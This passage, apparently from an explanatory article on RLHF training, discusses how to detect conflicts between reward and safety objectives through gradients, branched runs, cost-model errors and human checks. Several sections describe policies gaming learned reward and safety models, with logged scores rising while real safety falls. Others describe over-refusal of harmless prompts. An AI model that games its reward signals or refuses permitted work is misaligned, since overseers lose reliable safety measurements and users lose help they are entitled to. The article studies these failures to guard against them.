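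Developers often limit the length of the gradient too. Shortening the whole gradient doesn't change its direction, so a harmful update becomes smaller but remains harmful. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmless datasets in turn and averaged the success rate of harmful requests over the four stages. The average was 36.7% with ordinary training and 31.2% with a limit on gradient length, a small difference given that both figures varied by about 14 points. Training only on examples with moderate gradients reduced it to 10.2%.

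The KL penalty also contributes to the final step. The most reliable log therefore uses the change that the optimiser actually made to the parameters, Δθ:

predicted change in safety = g_s · Δθ

The safety gradient should come from prompts that weren't in the update, so that the two don't share noise. If the prediction is negative, the team can see which part of the loss was responsible by keeping separate running averages of the reward, safety and KL gradients. For each parameter, Adam divides all three averages by the same number, so the three parts add up to the actual update, apart from any weight decay (a small pull of the weights towards zero).

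### When small changes add up

Using the parameter update Δθ doesn't remove the error from curvature, which grows with the size of the step. Drops in the safety score can also be too small to detect one at a time. An update that lowers the score by 0.002 would be undetectable on a few hundred prompts, but 1,000 such updates would lower it by 2 points.

A team can check for both problems by adding up the predicted changes in the safety score over a stretch of training and comparing the total with the change measured on held-out prompts. If the predictions add up to −0.5 but the score has fallen by 2, the first-order calculation accounts for only a quarter of the drop.

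A gradient measurement may miss a sudden loss of safety. Earlier work, which Bach and colleagues build on, found that small random changes to a safety-trained model's weights barely affect its safety, while larger ones make it collapse abruptly. Within the range of small changes, the rate of harmful responses hardly varies with the weights, so its gradient doesn't show how close the model is to that collapse. The average score from a cost model might start to rise earlier, because it can increase as refusals become less firm, before the model complies.

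### Does a negative cosine predict damage?

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the cosine between two tasks' gradients wasn't strongly correlated with how much a joint update helped or hurt performance. They trained an image classifier on a target task, such as recognising objects in paintings, together with auxiliary images in other styles. Starting each time from the same parameters midway through training, they took one joint step and compared the model's performance on validation images with that of a model trained on the target alone. In some cases, the joint step did more damage when the gradients were closely aligned.

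The researchers suggest that a conflicting gradient can prevent overfitting. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty often opposes the gradient of the training loss but can still improve performance on new data.

This result is consistent with the Taylor expansion, which predicts the effect of a small step on the loss that produced the gradients, because Jiang and colleagues measured performance on other images. The same problem arises in RLHF when the gradients come from training prompts but the team cares about safety on new ones. Jiang and colleagues also found that damage was likely when the auxiliary images made the training data less like the test data. A cosine between two training gradients wouldn't reveal that shift.

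Zhang and Cheng report much better predictions from gradient similarity on molecular tasks. They trained pairs of tasks jointly and separately, and found a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training. Accepting only pairs with a gradient cosine of at least 0.10 avoided 77% of the harmful pairs and kept 85% of the helpful ones. They averaged the cosines over many steps, which reduces noise, and compared them with the results of whole training runs instead of single updates.

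Even so, the 0.10 threshold is little use for RLHF. The researchers could choose it because they had many pairs of tasks with known results. A team training for reward and safety has only one pair of objectives, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the same threshold would separate good runs from bad ones on a language model.

### Do corrected updates beat a well-chosen weight?

If gradient conflict holds training back, methods that correct it should produce models that no fixed weighting of the objectives can match. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this with models that translate English into French and Chinese. They first traced the trade-off front for fixed weightings by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They then trained models with five specialised methods, including PCGrad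 and MGDA. All five produced models on that same front.

The algebra of PCGrad helps to explain this. When two gradients conflict, the sum of the projected gradients is

(1 − c/a) g_r + (1 − c/b) g_s

where a and b are the squared norms of g_r and g_s, and c is their inner product. This is just a weighted sum whose weights change from step to step. For g_r = (3, 1) and g_s = (−1, 2), the weights are 1.1 and 1.2. For g_r = (30, 10), they are 1.01 and 3. PCGrad can prevent a safety loss in the second case, but so can a fixed weight of 3 on safety. In most of the translation runs, Xin and colleagues found that the weights hardly moved during training, so the specialised methods behaved much like fixed weights.

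Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by adding the losses with equal, untuned weights and using standard techniques against overfitting and instability. No specialised method consistently did better, in either supervised or reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that specialised methods often help by reducing overfitting, which ordinary regularisation can do with less computation.

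Earlier papers may have reported gains because they tuned the baselines poorly. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The standard deviation of the best result across different choices of those rates was six to seven times as large as the variation between random seeds. A new method can therefore beat a baseline in every repeated run only because its learning rates were a luckier choice.

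A trade-off in training may also disappear on new data. With French and Romanian, which had far fewer examples, the training losses showed a clear trade-off. On the test set there was none, because a fixed split of about 30:70 was best for both languages. In the French and Chinese experiment, larger models improved both languages, which suggests that limited model capacity partly caused the conflict there.

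Fixed weights do have a limit in theory. If every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of weights reaches each point on the Pareto front, so no method can beat well-chosen weights trained to convergence. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, and theoretical work such as *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) has returned to the question. Suppose that only three models are available:

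| Model | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

None of A, B and C beats another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front. But C never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, because either A or B always has a higher one.

This matters less for average scores in RLHF. Sending half the prompts to A and half to B gives 5 on both scores, which beats C. A single policy flexible enough to behave like that mixture would also beat C. Fixed weights can miss good models because the network can't represent that mixture or because training doesn't find it.

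### The strongest recent case for correction

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* has better evidence that correcting conflicts can help language models. Its method, RACO, takes the weighted sum of the two gradients and adds a correction that favours the objective making less progress. A parameter, c, sets the length of the correction. Without a limit, the correction can favour an objective the user gave little weight, so RACO caps each gradient's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that objective.

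One experiment trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the training pairs, so the two objectives conflicted on those pairs. With 80% of the weight on quality, all the methods improved the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, but only RACO also improved their conciseness score. On both models tested, RACO had a better Pareto front than every other method, including a weighted sum of the same losses. RACO differs from the weighted sum mainly in its correction, so that comparison bears directly on the dispute.

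*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (RACO) also reports better Pareto fronts on helpfulness and harmlessness for Qwen and Gemma models. The results were less decisive when GPT-5.1 judged the responses. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the baseline. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give a margin of error of about 11 points, so only four of the eight results are clearly better than chance. With equal weights, three of the eight win rates were slightly below 50%.

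The paper's theorem makes RACO's advantage harder to explain. Under its assumptions, any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the weighted loss, so ordinary training on the weighted sum would stop there too. The correction can still change which of these points the model approaches, or how far it gets before training ends, but longer training or a different learning rate might do the same. The researchers also chose c separately for different model families, which gave RACO a setting that the weighted sum doesn't have.

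Fang and colleagues found that projection contributed little to ORPG's results on helpfulness and safety, so gradient correction may matter more in preference training, where the same pair can produce opposing gradients throughout. In reinforcement learning, the policy can sample a new response that satisfies both objectives, and both gradients can then reinforce it.

### Testing the reward term directly

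The most direct test of whether the reward is lowering safety is still the branched comparison, which trains one copy of a checkpoint with the reward term and another without it. In Safe RLHF, keeping the weight on safety the same in both copies requires freezing the multiplier λ and also holding the safety gradient's weight at λ / (1 + λ) in the copy without the reward.

Adam's running average of gradients still contains old reward gradients, so the team should reset it in both copies. Adam also divides each gradient by a number that depends on the reward. If removing the reward shrinks that number, the safety updates become larger, and the copy without the reward may become safer even if the two objectives don't conflict. Freezing the divisors in both copies avoids this.

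After perhaps 20 updates, both copies answer the same held-out prompts, including dangerous ones. Suppose the checkpoint had a safety score of 2.0:

| With reward | Without reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.3 | The reward term turned a gain in safety into a loss |
| 2.2 | 2.5 | Safety improved, but the reward term slowed it down |
| 2.4 | 2.3 | No sign that the reward term lowered safety |

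Comparing the two copies prompt by prompt removes much of the variation between easy and dangerous prompts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.1 points. That error doesn't include the randomness of training, so the team should repeat the pair of runs with several seeds. At the speed of Fang and colleagues' mathematics run, one pair of 20-update runs would take about nine hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 19 days for the full sweep of weights and seeds.

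Jiang and colleagues built their training method, ForkMerge, around a similar comparison. It trains one copy of the model on the target task and another on both tasks for a set number of steps. It then searches for the mixture of the two copies' parameters that performs best on the target task's validation data, and continues training from there. They used several steps because single-step estimates were too noisy.

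The same search could help interpret a safety loss in RLHF. If a mixture of the two copies keeps most of the reward gain with little loss of safety, lowering the weight on reward may be enough. If safety falls steeply with even a small share of the reward-trained copy, changing the weight is less likely to help. The team should repeat the test at several checkpoints, because the conflicts in Fang and colleagues' runs appeared only in the last third of training.

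## What if the reward or safety signal is wrong?

Even a branched comparison gives the wrong answer if a faulty cost model scores both copies. Gradients, score correlations, cost curves and the Lagrange multiplier have the same weakness because they all rely on the outputs of two learned models. They detect a conflict between proxies, which may not match a conflict between helpfulness and safety as people would judge them.

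### How an error hides or creates a conflict

Let g_true be the gradient of safety as careful human judges would rate it. The safety gradient in a training log comes from the cost model, so

g_s = g_true + e

where e is the gradient of the average error in the learned safety score. The measured inner product is then

g_r · g_s = g_r · g_true + g_r · e

A large positive error term hides a real conflict, and a large negative one creates a false conflict. Both can happen with the reward gradient (3, 1):

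| g_true | e | g_s in the log | True inner product | Measured inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | −1 | +2 |
| (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 2) | +5 | −1 |

Larger batches reduce sampling noise, but they don't reduce e. A split-half comparison can't reveal it either, because both halves contain the same error.

Only errors that differ between responses affect the gradient. If the cost model rated every response 2 points too safe, e would be zero, because a constant error doesn't favour any response. But the measured average cost would be 2 points too low, and a constrained run would lower its multiplier too early.

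Even if the reward model is wrong, g_r is still the right gradient for predicting how a reward step will change safety, because the policy follows the learned reward gradient. The errors matter when a team asks what it gained in return for any loss of safety, because a higher reward may not mean a more helpful model.

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to score safety using only 8 of the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF. In one example, a user asked how to conceal the disposal of large amounts of expired toxic chemicals, and the response gave advice on choosing a hidden spot and removing the evidence. Environmental damage was not among the 8 categories, and the safety model gave the response a high score of 3.91. If a reward model also gave this answer a high score for its detail, the log would show no conflict between the two objectives.

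*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error, in which the cost model from Safe RLHF classed harmless answers as unsafe. In one example, someone writing a book asked how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The answer said that this takes a lockpick, and that otherwise the character should call a locksmith or wait. The model gave it a cost of 0.80. The model also classed as unsafe a reply that told a user not to attempt social engineering because it is "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to sensitivity to keywords, and add that harmful answers without those keywords can pass. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the errors are.

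Pandit and colleagues also blame the Bradley-Terry loss used to train the cost model on comparisons, which pushes one response's cost above the other's even when both are safe. They argue that this can push a safe response's cost above zero, the safety boundary, because k responses give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. However, the loss in Dai and colleagues' paper includes both responses' labels in every comparison. When a safe response's cost is zero, its label therefore pushes the cost down at least as hard as a comparison with a lower-cost response pushes it up.

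A gap between the safety scores of two safe answers is still a problem for detecting conflict, because the safety gradient can keep favouring a bland refusal over a useful answer that people consider equally acceptable. The log will then record a conflict with helpfulness.

### How accurate are the two models?

Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on a balanced mixture of the preference data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. On held-out data, the reward model ranked 73.95% of pairs in the same order as the annotators, and the cost model did so for 70.44%. The cost model also classified 85.83% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe.

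Guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly, so both models learned something useful. The ranking figures may understate their quality, because the annotators agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time. Some of the cost model's apparent mistakes probably come from noisy labels.

The classification figure is harder to apply to a trained policy, because harmful responses become rare. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, people labelled 2.45% of responses as harmful. If the cost model misclassified 14.17% of safe responses and 14.17% of harmful ones, it would flag about 16% of all responses, and only about one in eight of those flagged would be harmful. If the true harmful share then doubled to 4.9%, the flagged share would rise by less than two percentage points.

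The error rates also depend on which responses the model classifies. The cost model from the first round classified 95.62% of its test responses correctly, compared with 84.54% and 85.88% for the next two. Each round had its own test data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a drop is unsurprising because researchers had by then added prompts that exposed the policy's weaknesses.

A policy trained against the two models will produce more of whatever they score highly, including responses they overrate. Test accuracy on earlier responses can't measure this effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models did consistently better on validation tasks than models that only gave an answer, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used them to train a policy.

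### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. They could then score any policy with both the proxy and the gold model.

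The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − β log d), where d = √(KL distance from the starting policy)

Here α sets the initial gain, and β, which is separate from the KL coefficient, sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 at a KL distance of 7.4 and returns to its starting value at about 55. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less.

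A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies the same effect with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its scaling law includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The law held both for choosing the highest-reward response from several samples and for tilting the policy's probabilities towards high-reward responses.

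In both studies the gold standard is itself a model. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that when a proxy score improves, the result on the real target can improve, stay the same or get worse, depending on the data and the objective.

When a run has separate reward and safety signals, over-optimising the reward model can make the trade-off look better than it is. Late in training, the logged reward might rise by one point for each point of safety lost. If actual helpfulness has already peaked, the policy may have become less safe without becoming more helpful.

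### When both scores rise and safety falls

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that samples several responses, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. The safety model wrongly accepts a few harmful responses. If these tend to have the highest rewards, sampling more responses makes the system more likely to return a harmful one. Suppose 1% of samples are harmful, pass the safety check and score above every safe response. The system then returns a harmful response 63% of the time with 100 samples, and 99% of the time with 500.

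This can happen even when both models' average errors are arbitrarily small, because the system searches for the rare cases where they are wrong. Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a policy can amplify these errors if it stays close to the distribution of accepted responses. But harmful responses that have already passed the check are still candidates.

The same thing can happen in RLHF, which changes the policy instead of selecting from samples. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to a prompt 1% of the time, and the cost model scores them the same as the safe ones, but they score 3 points higher on reward. If training finds the best policy under a KL penalty, the harmful share rises to 17% with a KL coefficient of 1 and to 80% with a coefficient of 0.5. Raising the weight on safety can't prevent this, because it changes the objective by the same amount for both kinds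 of answer.

If the cost model rated the harmful answers half a point safer, the learned reward and safety scores would rise together while human-judged safety fell. The training log would look normal because the reward and safety gradients would point in similar directions, average cost would fall, and a Lagrange multiplier might fall as well.

### Disagreement between a policy and its reward model

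Liu and colleagues propose a way to find prompts where a learned score may be wrong. They sample several responses from the starting policy and compare the probability the policy gives each response with its reward. The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) is

PACS = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

PACS standardises a response's reward and log-probability over the responses to the same prompt. If the reward is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the log-probability is 0.5 below, the response's PACS is 2.

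A second measure compares the two rankings of the responses:

K-T = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Liu and colleagues call this the Kendall-tau distance, but as they define it, 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Their method selects prompts with a low K-T value and a high average PACS, and collects new feedback on the responses. It then updates the reward model and trains the policy with PPO.

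In their safety experiment, the starting policy was a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on seven harm categories. The 1-billion-parameter reward model had learned from eight categories, only one of which overlapped with the policy's. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt and used either the unified cost model from Safe RLHF or GPT-4o in place of human annotators. As a control, they gave the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen responses. The unified cost model then scored the trained policies, with lower costs meaning safer responses:

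| PACS threshold | Responses that received feedback | Cost, feedback from cost model | Cost, feedback from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Random | 2.27 | 2.04 |
| 1.4 | High conflict | 1.59 | 1.31 |
| 1.6 | Random | −0.64 | −1.46 |
| 1.6 | High conflict | −2.90 | −3.53 |

PPO without new feedback had an average cost of 3.92. Selecting by conflict did better than random selection at both thresholds. Feedback from GPT-4o led to lower costs than feedback from the cost model used for scoring, so the benefit doesn't depend on using the same model for feedback and scoring.

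Liu and colleagues also conclude that a higher threshold works better because it picks out the most serious conflicts. The results for the random control make this doubtful. Raising the threshold from 1.4 to 1.6 selects fewer examples, and the random control uses the same smaller number, yet its cost fell by 2.91 points. That drop is larger than the gap between random and conflict-based selection at either threshold, so something other than the choice of examples must have had a large effect.

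PACS can fail too. It can flag a good answer simply because it is long, since longer responses usually have lower total log-probabilities. It also misses errors that the policy and reward model share. The toxic-waste answer stood out because the policy gave it a low probability, which Liu and colleagues say may have happened for unrelated reasons. If the policy had favoured the answer as strongly as the reward model did, its PACS would have been low.

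PACS compares one learned score with the policy's own probabilities, so a high PACS also doesn't mean that reward and safety conflict. The safety experiment had no separate helpfulness reward. A rare response that scores highly on both helpfulness and safety could have a high PACS with each model, even though the two models agree. If a common response had high reward and low safety, the objectives would clearly conflict, but the policy and the reward model would disagree little about it. PACS is best used to choose which responses people should check.

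### What a held-out safety test guarantees

Chittepu and colleagues deal with a different source of error, the limited number of responses used to estimate average cost. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, it uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. The finished model then answers the m test prompts, and the method calculates

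upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 3 and the limit is zero. At 90% confidence, 400 test prompts give an upper bound of about −0.11, so the model passes. With 100 prompts the bound is about +0.09, so a model with the same average fails.

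The guarantee assumes that the test responses are independent, that their average cost is approximately normally distributed, and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would break the last assumption. A team that keeps adjusting a failed model and testing it on the same prompts could no longer claim the stated confidence, because one version might eventually pass by luck.

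The guarantee allows a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and there were no failures in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee, but only narrowly.

"Unsafe" here means the average learned cost is above the limit. If the cost model rates the policy's responses 0.5 points too safe on average, a bound of −0.11 corresponds to a true average cost of up to +0.39. More test prompts would make the estimate of the learned cost more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The 30 trials don't test for it, because they used the same learned cost to define success.

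### Did rewarding refusals create part of the trade-off?

A safety signal can also be wrong because it rewards the wrong behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes earlier training that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Under such a reward, response D to the serial-killer prompt, which declined to give instructions but still offered help, would score no higher than a flat refusal.

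Their alternative judges the content of the answer. One model scores its safety s from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = h × s

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and gets a reward of 0. A flat refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer that explains the risks and suggests a legitimate alternative might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score includes indirect help like this as well as direct answers.

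Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. Reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety policy compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

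Changing the safety training made the model much more helpful without making it less safe, so part of the apparent trade-off came from rewarding refusals. The reward formula may not explain the whole gain, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning.

The automatic grades are weaker evidence than the human comparisons. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But on that scale a hard refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers useful alternatives scores 3, so it measures much the same thing that the new training rewarded. In the human comparisons, reviewers could use their own idea of helpfulness.

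A team can check its own cost model for this problem by using it to score flat refusals and safe, useful answers to the same dangerous prompts. If people consider both safe but the cost model scores the refusals as much safer, some of the measured conflict between reward and safety comes from the cost model's error.

### Checks outside the training signals

The most direct check is to have people label new responses from the current policy. Labels on the original preference data don't help much, because the policy no longer generates those responses. The labels are also more trustworthy if annotators judge safety separately from helpfulness. In a quality inspection for Safe RLHF, researchers approved at least 90% of the labels when annotators judged the two separately, but fewer than 80% when annotators gave a single overall preference.

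A random sample of responses gives an unbiased estimate of how often the policy is harmful. If reviewers find no harmful responses among 300, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A second sample can target likely errors, such as responses with high reward and low cost, or with a high PACS. The team should keep the two samples separate, because harmful responses will usually be more common in the targeted one.

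Human labels can also replace the cost model in a branched comparison. Suppose reviewers find 4% of responses harmful in the copy trained with the reward term and 2% in the copy trained without it. With 1,000 responses from each copy, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points. The 2-point difference would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the reward term is making the policy less safe, even if the cost model shows no change.

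An automatic judge is cheaper, but it should not share the cost model's training data. The unified cost model that scored the PACS experiment and the reward model under test were both trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so they could make the same mistakes. GPT-4o is more independent, though people still need to check some of its verdicts. Once a team uses a judge to choose between checkpoints, that judge is part of the optimisation, so the final evaluation needs a different judge.

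Neither kind of harm check can detect a policy that has become safe by refusing too much. To detect one, the team needs harmless prompts that look dangerous. Yuan and colleagues included such prompts among 620 questions related to biological risks. On those questions, the safe-completion model matched the refusal model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues tested their cost model on XSTest, a benchmark built around such prompts. A test like this can show whether a cost model penalises harmless answers, and the team can run it before any policy learns from that model.

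Comparing the learned safety score with these outside checks helps to identify the kind of error:

| Learned safety score | Harmful responses, by human label | Refusals of harmless prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | More | No change | The cost model is missing a real loss of safety |
| Falls | No change | No change | The cost model is penalising safe answers |
| Rises | Fewer | More | Safety has improved, partly through needless refusals |
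| Rises | No change | More | The policy is refusing more without becoming safer |
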